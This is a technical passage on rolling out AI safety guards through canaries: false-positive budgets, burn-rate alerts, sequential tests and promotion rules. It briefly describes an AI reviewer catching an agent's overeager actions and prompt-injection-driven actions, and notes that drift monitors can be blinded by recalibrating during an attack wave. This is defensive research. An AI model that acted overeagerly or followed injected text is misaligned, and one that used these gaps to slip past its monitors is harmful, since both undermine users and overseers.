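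For organisations, even a tiny correlation matters. With 1,000 requests per organisation and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 11.

Deng and colleagues consider this formula of limited practical value because it assumes that every user sends the same number of requests. If 90% of users send five requests and 10% send 55, the average is still ten, but at the same correlation the factor rises from 3.7 to about 10.5. The canary would then need roughly 300,000 requests, which would take a month at 1% of traffic.

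Their alternative is the delta method, which *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) calls especially popular because it takes so little computing. The operator counts each user's harmless requests *N* and false positives *S*, and calculates the overall rate *r*. Then

standard error = √(sum over users of (*S* − *rN*)²) ÷ total requests

Suppose 1,000 users send ten harmless requests each and the guard wrongly blocks 50 of those requests, a rate of 0.5%. If the 50 requests come from 50 different users, the 95% interval runs from about 0.36% to 0.64%. If the guard instead blocks all ten requests from each of five users, the interval runs from roughly 0.06% to 0.94%. A dashboard that shows only the rate would look the same in both cases.

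Real logs can be far more lopsided than these examples. In Kireyev's largest group, 92.9% of 36,410 conversations came from network addresses that appeared more than once. In the GPT-3.5-turbo group, accounting for repeat users made the standard error 6.55 times larger, so reaching the same precision would take about 43 times as much data. Users in that group averaged only three conversations each, and if everyone had had exactly three, the data needed could have grown at most threefold. A small number of very heavy users must account for the rest. Kireyev was estimating how refusals affect users, not a false-positive rate, and he chose that pool for its risky prompts, so the factor of 43 is more a warning that repeat users can matter a lot than a forecast for a canary.

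Operators can estimate the correlation from the shadow log, which already records how flags are spread across users. The delta method also works on this log, so operators can calculate how large the canary must be before blocking anyone.

### What a sample of 5,000 could have missed

The same arithmetic applies to the 5,000 stored conversations that Anthropic replayed for its 2025 classifiers. Sharma and colleagues had set the thresholds to add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations, and then measured 0.38 points of extra refusals on Claude.ai. If that result is read as 19 false positives in 5,000, the 95% upper bound is about 0.56%, so the sample could not show that the rate on Claude.ai was below 0.5%. Showing that would have required 16 or fewer false positives. A guard with a true rate of 0.3% would meet that limit two times in three, and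 one with a true rate of 0.4% about one time in five.

Anthropic's announcement reported no statistically significant increase in refusals, but it used separate error bars for the guarded and unguarded systems. If the unguarded model refused 1% of conversations, two separate samples of 5,000 would often differ by up to 0.4 percentage points by chance. An operator can get a more sensitive test by replaying the same conversations through both systems and counting only those whose outcome changed. A net increase of 19 refusals would be strong evidence if 19 conversations became refusals and none stopped being refused, but weak evidence if 69 became refusals and 50 stopped being refused.

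The sample of about 5,000 conversations could have missed rare faults entirely. A fault that affects one conversation in 5,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample that size, but it would affect 200 conversations a day on a service that handles a million. If 2% of the conversations were about pharmacology, the sample held about 100 of them. Even if the guards had blocked none of those, the true block rate for pharmacology could have been as high as 3%. The sample came from free and Pro accounts, so it contained no evidence about business customers.

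With a much better guard, such as the later system for which Cunningham and colleagues measured a 0.05% flag rate, a sample of 5,000 items would contain two or three flags. That is few enough to rule out a rate of 0.5%, but too few to show reviewers much about which kinds of harmless requests the guard gets wrong.

### Wider or longer, and how many metrics

An operator who needs more data can widen the canary or wait. For almost all of LinkedIn's metrics, an experiment on 10% of users for one week was more likely to give a statistically significant result than one on 5% for two weeks, because the benefit of waiting shrank sharply after the first week (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018, *SQR*). Most LinkedIn staff who were polled had chosen the longer run.

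Returning users are one likely reason. On the example service, where 50,000 people send 20 requests a day each, a 1% canary holds the same 500 people every day. If requests from the same user have a correlation of 0.3, the first day's 10,000 requests count as about 1,500 independent ones. A full week's 70,000 count as about 1,640, and the total would never exceed 1,670 however long the canary ran. The 10.6 days in the table therefore apply only if new users keep arriving. With the same 500 people, the operator could never confirm a true rate of 0.3% or 0.4%. A canary of 5% of users would let the operator confirm 0.3% within a day, and confirming 0.4% in that time would take 25% of users. Requests sent weeks apart are probably less alike than requests in one sitting, so a real canary would gain somewhat more from waiting than these figures suggest.

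A full week is still worthwhile because, as Xu and colleagues note, a one-day experiment over-represents heavy users. They run the main measuring stage for at least a week to cover the weekly cycle. Google notes that slowdowns tend to appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs only at night may miss them. It also recommends running one canary at a time, since overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. A team that releases every day therefore cannot give each release a week, but guards change less often than ordinary software, so their operators can usually wait that long.

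Measuring whether refusals drive users away may require a wide canary, whatever the false-positive rate. Kireyev found that, for about half of the models he could measure precisely, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. An operator can measure this effect by running the new guard silently on the control, then comparing people it blocked in the canary with people it would have blocked in the control. Suppose the guard flags 0.5% of requests, each from a different person, and 40% of people in the control write again. With 1% of traffic in the canary and 50 blocks a day, it would take about a day to detect a 17-point drop but six weeks to detect a 3-point drop. With 25% of traffic, detecting the 3-point drop would take a little over two days.

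Xu and colleagues favour an even split for this kind of comparison because it minimises the variance of the difference between the groups. That variance is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the canary's share of traffic. A 25% canary has an error margin only about 15% wider than an even split. When the canary is checked against an absolute limit, only its own size matters.

Every added metric creates another chance of a false alarm. If a release must pass twelve independent checks that each wrongly fail 5% of good releases, 46% of good releases will fail at least one. Google suggests ranking metrics by how clearly they indicate problems users would notice and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. LinkedIn monitors more than a hundred metrics per experiment and makes the test stricter to compensate. With 100 secondary metrics, a single bad result stops the release only if chance would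 produce it less than one time in a thousand. The few most important metrics keep the ordinary threshold of one in twenty.

Setting separate limits for languages or professions can cause a good guard to be rejected. If the operator demands proof that each of ten groups is within its limit, and a good guard has an 80% chance of passing each test, it passes all ten only 11% of the time. It is more practical to demand proof for the service as a whole and for the one or two groups most at risk, and to stop the rollout over any other group only if its false-positive rate is clearly above the limit.

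### An example ladder

Teams commonly widen a canary in steps such as 1%, 5%, 25% and 100% of traffic. These steps are a convention, and nobody has derived them as the best choice. Xu and colleagues counted more than 300 different sequences of steps at LinkedIn in 2015. The company's automated system later used 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% to keep the list of options short.

It is more important that each step provides information the previous one could not. For the example service of 50,000 people, the table shows how many harmless requests a badly faulty guard, which blocks 10% of them, would stop each day.

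| Stage | People | Wrongful blocks a day from a faulty guard | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or volunteers (optional) | A few hundred at most | Depends on use | Do the refusal message, appeals and rollback work? |
| 1% | 500 | 1,000 | Is the guard badly broken? |
| 5% | 2,500 | 5,000 | Is the overall false-positive rate within 0.5%? |
| 25% | 12,500 | 25,000 | Are specialists within their limits, and do blocked users leave? |
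| 100% | 50,000 | 100,000 | Does the guard cope with full load and a changing public? |

The first stage can be short. At 1% of traffic, the first hundred harmless requests arrive within 15 minutes, and the faulty guard would block about ten of them. A guard at the limit would be expected to block one in two hundred. Keeping the stage open through one daily peak also tests the guard's speed. Xu and colleagues warn against staying at small percentages in the hope of a significant result, a mistake they found to be common. LinkedIn's experiments averaged six days at 5% and six and a half at 50%, although the two stages have different purposes.

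LinkedIn's automated method expands a small stage once the risk appears tolerable, and accepts up to a 20% chance of expanding wrongly because LinkedIn can catch bad experiments quickly. In a replay of 484 past experiments, it would have expanded 58% of them after one day at 5% of traffic, and a full week's data would not have reversed any of those decisions. Those experiments were mostly changes to a website, where a problem tends to affect many users slightly. A guard can work well for nearly everyone but very badly for a few professions, and one good day at 5% of traffic, with perhaps 50 pharmacologists in the canary, provides little evidence about them. A 20% risk may be acceptable for the step from 1% to 5% of traffic, but the stricter 5% test should apply before the step to 25%.

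If the true rate is close to the limit, the 5% stage on a service of this size can't show which side of the limit it falls on. The operator must then either expand to 25% without knowing or improve the guard first. A larger service could use smaller stages, since 1% of 50 million users is enough to answer almost any of these questions. A service with 2,000 users might as well go straight from staff to half of all users.

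The jump from 25% to 100% quadruples the load on the machines that run the guard. If capacity is in doubt, Xu and colleagues would add a stop, such as at 75%, for a day or less that includes peak traffic. They also describe keeping about 5% of users on the old version for a month or more to see whether an effect lasts, but only when there is a specific question to answer. With a guard, those users would remain exposed to whatever misuse the new version stops.

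## How is the budget monitored during the canary and after it?

During a canary, the operator has to notice within minutes if a new guard is blocking a large share of harmless requests, and burn-rate alerts suit this task. The operator also has to establish whether the false-positive rate is under the limit, which takes hours or days and suits sequential tests.

### Burn-rate alerts for false positives

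The burn rate is the current false-positive rate divided by the budgeted rate. If the budget is 0.5% of harmless requests over 30 days, a guard that wrongly blocks 0.5% has a burn rate of 1 and uses up the budget in 30 days. At 5%, the burn rate is 10 and the budget lasts three days. A guard that blocks everything has a burn rate of 200, the highest possible, and uses up the budget in 3.6 hours.

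An alert that fires whenever the rate over the last ten minutes exceeds the limit would fire too often. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on service level objectives (the reliability targets behind error budgets), points out that such an alert could fire 144 times a day on a service that meets its objective. On a service with a million requests a day, a 1% guard canary handles about 70 requests in ten minutes, so a single false positive gives a rate of 1.4%. A guard with a true rate of 0.25%, half the limit, would set off about 23 alerts a day. A much longer window is steadier, but the alert can then stay active for a day or more after engineers fix a severe fault.

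Google recommends pairing a long window with one a twelfth as long, and alerting only if the burn rate is above the threshold in both. The long window shows that the fault has used a meaningful part of the budget. The short one shows that the fault is still going on, so the alert stops soon after the repair. With a 0.5% budget over 30 days, Google's suggested settings translate as follows:

| Burn rate above | In both windows | Budget spent | False-positive rate | Response |
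|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour and 5 minutes | 2% | 7.2% | Page an engineer |
| 6 | 6 hours and 30 minutes | 5% | 3% | Page an engineer |
| 3 | 24 hours and 2 hours | 10% | 1.5% | Open a ticket |
| 1 | 3 days and 6 hours | 10% | 0.5% | Open a ticket |

A guard that uses 2% of its 30-day budget in one hour is using it at 14.4 times the even pace, because 30 days contain 720 hours and 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. At full traffic, the example service is allowed 150,000 wrongful blocks in 30 days. A guard that blocks 7.2% of harmless requests makes 3,000 in an hour, which is 2% of that budget.

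Google developed these numbers for server errors and offers them as starting points. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that research on canaries mostly concerns ordinary software, and that few people have formally studied how it transfers to models on changing traffic. It treats the length of the comparison window as something to test by experiment. The 14.4 alert also can't fire if an operator tolerates a 10% false-positive rate for a small group, because the burn rate can then never exceed 10.

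Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* describes a product with the same pairing of long and short windows. Google Cloud's *Alerting on budget burn rate* says its service cannot use a compliance period longer than 24 hours, so an operator using it would have to build the three-day alert another way.

All of these alerts depend on a count of false positives, but reviewers may take a day to judge the flags. Until then, an operator can alert on the flag rate, which is roughly an upper limit on the false-positive rate. At a flag rate of 7.2%, a 1% canary produces about 30 flags an hour, which one person can read in an hour at two minutes each. If most of them turn out to be attacks, the guard is working as intended.

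### Why the canary needs its own denominator

Suppose a 1% canary blocks every harmless request it receives. The false-positive rate for the whole service is then only 1%, a burn rate of 2, and neither paging alert would fire. If there were no other false positives, the three-day alert would open a ticket after about 36 hours. Until then, the 500 people in the canary would have no working chatbot.

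The burn rate is 200 when measured against the canary's own requests. The one-hour alert would fire in under five minutes, even if the fault began after an hour of normal operation.

The rate for the whole service is still worth tracking because it shows how much of the shared budget the canary is using. A guard that blocks everything would exhaust the month's budget in 3.6 hours at full traffic, or in 15 days at 1% of traffic.

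Alerts are too sensitive when a canary gets little traffic. If it covers one business customer that sends ten harmless requests an hour, a single false positive gives an hourly rate of 10% and a burn rate of 20, which is enough to page someone. Google Cloud warns of the same problem in low-traffic hours. Google suggests combining small services into one count, lengthening the window or generating artificial traffic. For a guard, the artificial traffic could be a steady supply of prompts known to be harmless. These prompts need a separate count, because if they all pass, they can hide false positives among real users.

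### Why hourly significance tests raise false alarms

Burn-rate alerts react to large faults but don't control how often chance alone triggers them. An engineer might therefore compare the canary with the control every hour using an ordinary significance test and stop the canary as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level.

The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to one test at a sample size fixed in advance, and each further check raises it. If the two guards are identical, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 26% after 24 equally spaced checks and about 40% after a week of hourly checks. It would be 71% after 24 independent tests, but the risk grows more slowly here because successive hourly checks share most of their data.

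Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that Netflix developers repeatedly reran tests designed for a single use, hoping to catch faults early. The researchers simulated 100 comparisons between two streams of data drawn from the same distribution, testing after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per stream. The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 comparisons respectively, while the researchers' sequential test raised none.

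### A sequential test, worked through

A sequential test sets its stopping rules so that the risk of error stays limited however often the operator checks the results. The oldest is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. It compares two possible false-positive rates, say 0.25% for a good guard and 0.75% for a bad one, and as data arrives, it updates a score that shows which rate fits better.

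The score starts at zero. A false positive is three times as likely under the bad rate as under the good rate, so each one adds ln(0.0075 ÷ 0.0025), or 1.099. A harmless request that passes is slightly more likely under the good rate, so each one subtracts ln(0.9975 ÷ 0.9925), or about 0.00503. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the test accepts the guard when the score falls to −2.944 and rejects it when it rises to +2.944, where 2.944 is ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05).

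If there are no false positives, the score reaches the lower boundary after 2.944 ÷ 0.00503, or about 586 harmless requests. Two false positives can't reach the upper boundary, since they add only 2.197. Three add 3.296, which is enough if they arrive within about the first 70 requests. Later on, rejection takes more of them:

| False positives so far | Reject if the latest came by request | Accept if there are no more by request |
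|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 586 |
| 1 | – | 806 |
| 2 | – | 1,026 |
| 3 | 72 | 1,245 |
| 4 | 292 | 1,465 |
| 5 | 512 | 1,685 |

Each false positive postpones acceptance by about 220 requests. Between the two boundaries, the canary simply continues.

A fixed-sample test with the same two rates and risks would need about 2,000 harmless requests. The sequential test needs about 1,170 on average if the guard's true rate is 0.25%, and about 820 if it is 0.75%. If the canary receives 1% of a million daily requests, the sequential test takes roughly three hours in the first case and two in the second.

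But the 5% risks apply only to those two rates. A guard with a true rate of exactly 0.5% would pass more than a third of the time. An operator who wants evidence that the rate is below 0.5% should make 0.5% the bad rate. The guard would then pass after 1,173 harmless requests if it flagged none of them, and a guard with a true rate of 0.25% would need about 3,400 requests on average.

Repeated blocks of the same user can also distort the test. If the pharmacology student asks about venom and retries twice, the test could reject a guard because of three blocks from one person. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) states that, for a similar test, the false-alarm guarantee doesn't require events to be independent, but it does require that the chance of the next event, given everything so far, never exceed the reference rate. A student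 who has just been blocked has a far higher chance than 0.25% of being blocked again, so the condition fails. Counting only each user's first block, against a limit set per user, avoids most of the problem.

The same paper also describes a test that doesn't require the operator to choose one bad rate in advance. The test calculates the likelihood ratio for each rate in a grid above the reference and raises an alarm when the equally weighted average of these ratios reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. With a 5% risk, the threshold is 20. Because the grid covers a range of rates, the test can respond to both a moderately bad guard and a disastrous one.

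### Confidence sequences

A test gives a yes or no, but an operator usually also wants to know the rate. A confidence sequence is a range of plausible rates that the operator recalculates as data arrive. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every moment of the canary. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which studies systems whose true labels arrive late, explains that an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one sample size chosen in advance.

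One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against a proposed rate. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each request at odds that would be fair if the proposed rate were true. If it is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. If the gambler reaches 20, the operator discards the proposed rate. *AdapBench* (2026), which applies the method to speed tests of software, runs such bets against a grid of values at once, and the values that are not discarded form the confidence sequence.

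For rare events there is a compact formula. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, derive one that allows the rate of events to vary over the day. With its tuning parameter set to 1 before the canary starts, the 95% range consists of every expected number of false positives *L* for which

*n*! × e^*L* ÷ (1 + *L*)^(*n* + 1) ≤ 20

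where *n* is the number observed so far. Suppose the canary has produced 50 false positives in 10,000 harmless requests. The formula accepts any *L* from about 30.6 to 76.2, which means a rate between 0.31% and 0.76%. An ordinary interval for the same data runs from about 0.37% to 0.66%. The extra width is the price of being able to look at any time. A guard with a true rate of 0.3% would need roughly 10,500 requests at the expected pace before the upper end fell below 0.5%. The formula assumes that false positives arrive independently, so clustering makes this range too narrow as well.

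Reviewers often deliver their labels in daily batches, and a simpler method may be enough for these. Spotify data scientists Schultzberg and Ankargren say in *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* that the choice of test should depend partly on whether data arrive in batches or as a stream. If an operator plans exactly five daily checks and runs each at the 1% level, the total risk of a false alarm can't exceed 5%.

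Sequential tests can be fast when data are plentiful. Lindon and colleagues describe two canaries of Netflix's viewing software. In one, the delay between pressing play and the start of a film had increased, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. In the other, a bug stopped some films from starting, and the test caught it in 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier tests would have taken at least 30 minutes. But Netflix counts an event whenever a film starts, while a good guard produces a false positive only once in hundreds of requests, so an operator shouldn't expect a verdict on a 0.5% limit as quickly.

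Lindon and colleagues also added a rule for ending a canary when nothing is wrong, because a test that stops only when it detects a difference could run forever. The developer chooses a difference too small to matter, and the canary ends once the confidence sequence rules out anything larger.

*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes a production canary that split devices evenly between the old and new versions of a program. The canary tracked out-of-memory failures, which may happen long after a program starts, and the paper's method detected an increase almost immediately. Appeals against a guard also arrive late, and people who joined the canary yesterday have had longer to appeal than those who joined this morning.

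### Signals that arrive before the labels

Until reviewers have judged the flags, the operator has to rely on signals that computers can count. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends tracking unusual refusal patterns and the delay of interventions as part of a service's reliability objective. For a guard canary, the most useful signals are these:

| Signal | What a rise may mean | Why it can mislead |
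|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | The guard stops more harmless requests | Attacks raise it too |
| Retries after a block | Users have a legitimate need and are trying again | Attackers also retry |
| Abandoned sessions | Blocked users are giving up | Sessions also end because the user got an answer |
| Appeals and complaints | Users think the guard was wrong | Few people complain, and often late |
| Latency | The guard is slow or sends too much to a second check | The model or network may be slow |
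| Timeouts | The guard can't keep up with traffic | Automatic retries in the software can hide them |
| Fail-open events | Requests are getting through unchecked | Measured false positives fall |

Fail-open events should have their own alert because they lower the measured false-positive rate. Suppose a guard wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests it checks, but times out on 40% of all requests and lets those through. Its measured rate across all harmless requests falls to 0.3%, and it might well pass a sequential test despite failing to check 40% of requests. If the guard fails closed instead, each timeout on a harmless request stops a user and should count against the budget.

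A guard can also return nothing useful without reporting an error. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested reasoning models as guards with limited output. With a 16-token limit, three models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) returned no valid safety score in 100 attempts each, because their hidden reasoning used up the tokens. The software gave these empty replies a default score. Operators should count valid verdicts and treat empty replies as failures.

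Average latency can stay the same while the slowest requests get slower, so Lindon and colleagues compare whole distributions. Those slow requests matter most to users who already have slow connections. A two-stage guard tends to produce this pattern. If 5.5% of requests go to a larger classifier that takes an extra second, the average delay rises by only 55 milliseconds and the median doesn't change, but about one request in 18 takes a second longer.

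Complaints rise and fall with the time of day, so tracking the canary's share of them is more reliable than setting a fixed hourly threshold. If the canary holds 1% of users and the new guard is no more annoying than the old one, about 1% of complaints should come from the canary at any hour. Lindon and Malek developed sequential tests for such comparisons, which remain valid when overall rates change over time. For example, a test against a fivefold rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would fire if three of the first 46 complaints came from the canary. The operator should count each person once, so that repeated complaints from one person can't trigger the alarm.

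With this many signals, some alerts will prove useless. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes health checks that compare a test group with a control, as Google's canary system does. But Meta's system also reports each check's precision and recall to its owner. An operator could keep the same record for the alerts on a guard. If only two of 20 complaint alerts have been right, engineers will soon start ignoring them, and the threshold needs changing before they do.

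### After promotion, when the control disappears

Once the guard covers all traffic, no comparable group of users remains under the old one, and a change in the requests can push the guard over its budget even if the guard itself hasn't changed. In the earlier example, the guard flags 20% of pharmacology questions and 0.1% of everything else. If exam season doubles pharmacology's share of harmless requests from 2% to 4%, the overall rate rises from about 0.5% to about 0.9%, a burn rate of 1.8. The rate for each subject stays the same, so the operator can tell that the increase came from the traffic rather than the guard.

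An operator who keeps the previous guard running in shadow mode can use it as a partial substitute for the control. If both guards flag more than before, the traffic has probably changed. If only the new guard does, the cause is more likely the new guard or the model behind it.

Comparing two guards on the same requests also saves reviewers' time. Requests on which the guards agree don't affect the difference between their error rates, so reviewers need to label only the disagreements. Suppose that out of a million requests, the new guard flags 5,000, the old one flags 4,800, and both flag 4,500 of the same requests. Reviewers then need to label only 800 requests, the 500 that only the new guard flagged and the 300 that only the old one flagged. If 470 of the 500 and 295 of the 300 are harmless, the new guard makes 175 more false positives per million requests and catches 25 more harmful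 ones.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) turns this idea into a sequential test of whether a model update is worse than the version it replaces. In the main tests, the method raised no false alarms in 2,406 runs where the update was no worse. When the update only compressed an existing component, a median of 24 labels was enough to certify it. The tests covered model updates, not guards on live traffic. Because the method measures the difference between two versions, it can't show that either guard is within the 0.5% budget.

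Running the old guard in shadow mode also provides an imperfect control, because the new guard changes the traffic that the old guard scores. If the new guard stops a response halfway, the old guard cannot score the rest. If the new guard causes users to rephrase a question, the old guard scores the rephrased version.

A guard needs to be checked again when the model behind it is replaced, even if the guard itself is unchanged. A probe can drift because it reads the model's activations, but a guard that reads only text can also be affected. If the new model writes answers twice as long, a streaming guard has twice as much text to flag. Before switching users to the new model, an operator can run the old guard in shadow mode on the new model's answers and compare its flag rate with the current one. For agents, the survey similarly recommends repeating stress tests when their pattern of tool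 calls changes.

### Detecting a shift in the guard's scores

An operator can look for changes without labels by monitoring the scores the guard assigns. Leong tested this on four safety classifiers in a preprint. In that paper, "canary" means a second classifier whose scores Leong compares with the main guard's, not a share of traffic.

The monitor keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and compares them with a fixed set of reference scores. For every possible value, it calculates the share of scores in each set that are at or below that value. It raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two shares exceeds a threshold. Leong set the threshold using 50 streams of ordinary harmless prompts in which nothing changed.

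Each of 800 test runs had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, jailbreaks or text in Singlish. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream with no change. 86.8% of runs met both conditions. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

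The shifted prompts were mostly harmful, while the reference prompts were harmless. A good guard scores harmful prompts higher, so the monitor may have raised the alarm because the guard was working. Leong therefore says that the 86.8% measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of lost accuracy.

The results on harmless traffic matter more for a false-positive budget. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts, programming, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate of one classifier's monitor rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. Creative writing caused most of the trouble. The guard scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed those before the test. Any harmless prompts among them would have been false positives of the guard itself, and an operator would want to read them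 first.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high for a busy service. The best of the four classifiers had false alarms on 2% of 500-prompt streams. A service that handles a million requests a day would process 2,000 such streams, so the monitor could produce about 40 false alarms daily. An operator would need to monitor a small sample of requests or set the threshold for a much longer run.

The monitor also has trouble detecting small, persistent changes. In one simulation, about 20% of traffic had to be unusual for it to detect the change in 80% of runs. A method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% and took about 930 prompts. But on mixed harmless traffic, one run of CUSUM raised false alarms on practically every stream and another on only 6.6%. Leong did not reconcile the two results and does not claim that the method is robust.

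Recalibrating on recent traffic removes many false alarms, but the operator has to know what that traffic contains. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* warns that the drift that prompts an update can corrupt the updated version. If an operator recalibrates during a wave of attacks, the monitor will treat attacks as normal from then on. Reviewers should read a random sample of the recent requests before the operator recalibrates on them.

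## When should a guard be promoted, held or rolled back?

The operator should write down the decision rule before the canary starts, because afterwards it's easy to find reasons to promote a guard that took months to build. At Cloudflare, the team that owns a service has to define in advance which metrics indicate success or failure, how the release will widen and what to do if a step fails (Cloudflare, 2026).

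A simple rule compares the 95% confidence interval around the measured false-positive rate with the budget. The operator promotes the guard if the whole interval is below the budget and rolls it back if the whole interval is above. Otherwise, the operator holds the canary at its current size and collects more data.

### Three results against a limit of 0.5%

Suppose the budget is 0.5% and the canary has handled 30,000 harmless requests. A guard exactly at the limit would wrongly block 150 of them on average.

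| False positives | Measured rate | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.35% | 0.28% to 0.42% | Promote |
| 165 | 0.55% | 0.47% to 0.63% | Hold |
| 210 | 0.70% | 0.61% to 0.79% | Roll back |

At this sample size, the operator promotes a guard with 127 false positives or fewer and rolls back one with 176 or more. The operator holds the guard with 165, which is above the limit, because a guard whose true rate is exactly at the limit would produce at least that many false positives about 12% of the time.

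The rule also often holds good guards. A guard with a true rate of 0.4% passes about three times in four, and one with a true rate of 0.45% only about one time in four. If the second guard's measured rate stayed at 0.55%, the canary would need about 84,000 harmless requests in total before the lower end of the interval rose above 0.5%, which would take more than eight days at 10,000 requests a day. If the true rate is almost exactly 0.5%, the canary may never be conclusive, so the plan needs an end date for the hold. A sensible default is to change the guard on that date and start a new canary.

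These intervals assume independent requests. If each user sends ten requests with a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the margins are about 1.9 times as wide. The first interval then runs from 0.22% to 0.48% and the third from 0.52% to 0.88%, which barely leaves the decisions unchanged. The intervals also assume that the operator checks the results only once, so an operator who checks every day needs sequential boundaries instead.

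A rollback only helps users if the previous guard was better. If the old guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, rolling back because the new one wrongly blocks 0.7% makes things worse. In that case, engineers might keep the new guard on its current share of traffic while they repair it.

### Why the false-positive rate can't decide alone

A guard that never fires has no false positives, so after 30,000 harmless requests the upper bound on its false-positive rate would be about 0.01%, and it would qualify for promotion. GitLab's rate limiter, which crashed on nearly every request and let those requests through, would also have qualified. The plan therefore also needs a minimum recall on staged attacks.

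OpenAI measured both before relying on a guard for Codex, its coding agent. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment on the user's machine, and must ask before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second agent that can answer these requests for the user. This agent approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves, though a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100% on this measure.

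The evidence that the reviewer also stops dangerous actions comes from synthetic tests. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers, and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, in which text from an outside source tries to take control of the agent. The 99.3% figure covers three types of attack. When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%, although they say most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block. If the minimum recall were 95%, this guard would pass on the narrower test and fail on the wider one, so the plan has to name the test set as well as the minimum.

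The test set also has to be large enough to show that the guard meets the minimum catch rate. If the minimum is 90%, catching 48 of 50 staged attacks isn't enough, because the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 86%. Catching 285 of 300 is a slightly lower rate but much better evidence, because the lower end is about 92%.

Auto-review also shows how much a promotion decision can depend on the denominator. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer denied seven of those. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If all seven denials were mistakes, the false-positive rate was about 1% of reviewed actions or 0.07% of all actions. Counting only the three denials that interrupted the user, it was 0.03% of all actions. The first figure exceeds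 a 0.5% budget, while the other two are well within it.

The plan should also set separate limits on latency, preferably for the slowest 1% of requests at the busiest hour, and on the false-positive rate for any group especially at risk. If 60 of the first guard's 105 false positives came from 600 pharmacology questions, the rate for that group would be 10%, with an interval of 7.6% to 12.4%. The guard would clearly fail a 2% limit for pharmacology, even though it passes overall.

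The last gate requires someone to have rolled the guard back on the canary. A guard that fails any of these gates shouldn't be extended to everyone in its current form, but it may need only a small change.

### Choices between promotion and removal

The quickest change is to raise the threshold. Suppose the stored scores show that 45 of the second guard's 165 false positives were only just above it. A slightly higher threshold would leave 120, a rate of 0.40% with an interval of 0.33% to 0.47%. The true rate is probably higher, because the operator chose the new threshold using those same requests. Before treating the result as a pass, the operator should confirm it on fresh traffic and repeat the attack tests, because a higher threshold also lets more attacks through.

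The operator can also narrow the guard's scope. If pharmacology questions cause most of the false positives, the guard can stay in shadow mode for those and enforce on everything else. The student then gets an answer about snake venom, but attackers may learn to present their questions as pharmacology. An exemption for verified people is harder to exploit. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a personal blog post, OpenAI has a programme that makes its cybersecurity classifier less sensitive for verified security professionals, though some applicants have waited weeks.

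A false positive does less harm when the guard triggers a fallback instead of a refusal. If the plan sets a separate budget of 1% for fallbacks, the operator can promote the second guard in that form, because the upper end of its interval is 0.63%. The operator has to set that budget before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose one large enough for any failed guard to pass. With agents, explaining a denial has a similar effect. The reviewer in Auto-review gives Codex its reasons for a denial, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases.

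The operator can also enforce only the guard's most confident verdicts and leave the rest to the existing system. *SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a deployment at Xiaohongshu, a large Chinese social platform. An older model based on decision trees flags suspicious accounts. SIRF, a language model trained on the platform's own policies, then classifies each flagged account as risky, benign or borderline.

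SIRF changes the outcome only for accounts it classifies with very high confidence. It escalates those it classifies as risky, about 10% of the accounts the older model flagged. It releases those it classifies as benign, which corrects about 20% of the older model's false positives. All other flagged accounts stay under the restrictions that the older model triggered. SIRF never acts automatically on borderline accounts because no model in the tests could identify many of them with high precision.

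SIRF's score is the probability that the model assigns to the first token of its verdict that distinguishes one category from the others. Operators can move the cut-offs without retraining the model, but a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that the verdict has a 95% chance of being right. The policy training made SIRF more overconfident than an otherwise identical model. Operators who copy this design should therefore use labelled examples to set the cut-offs.

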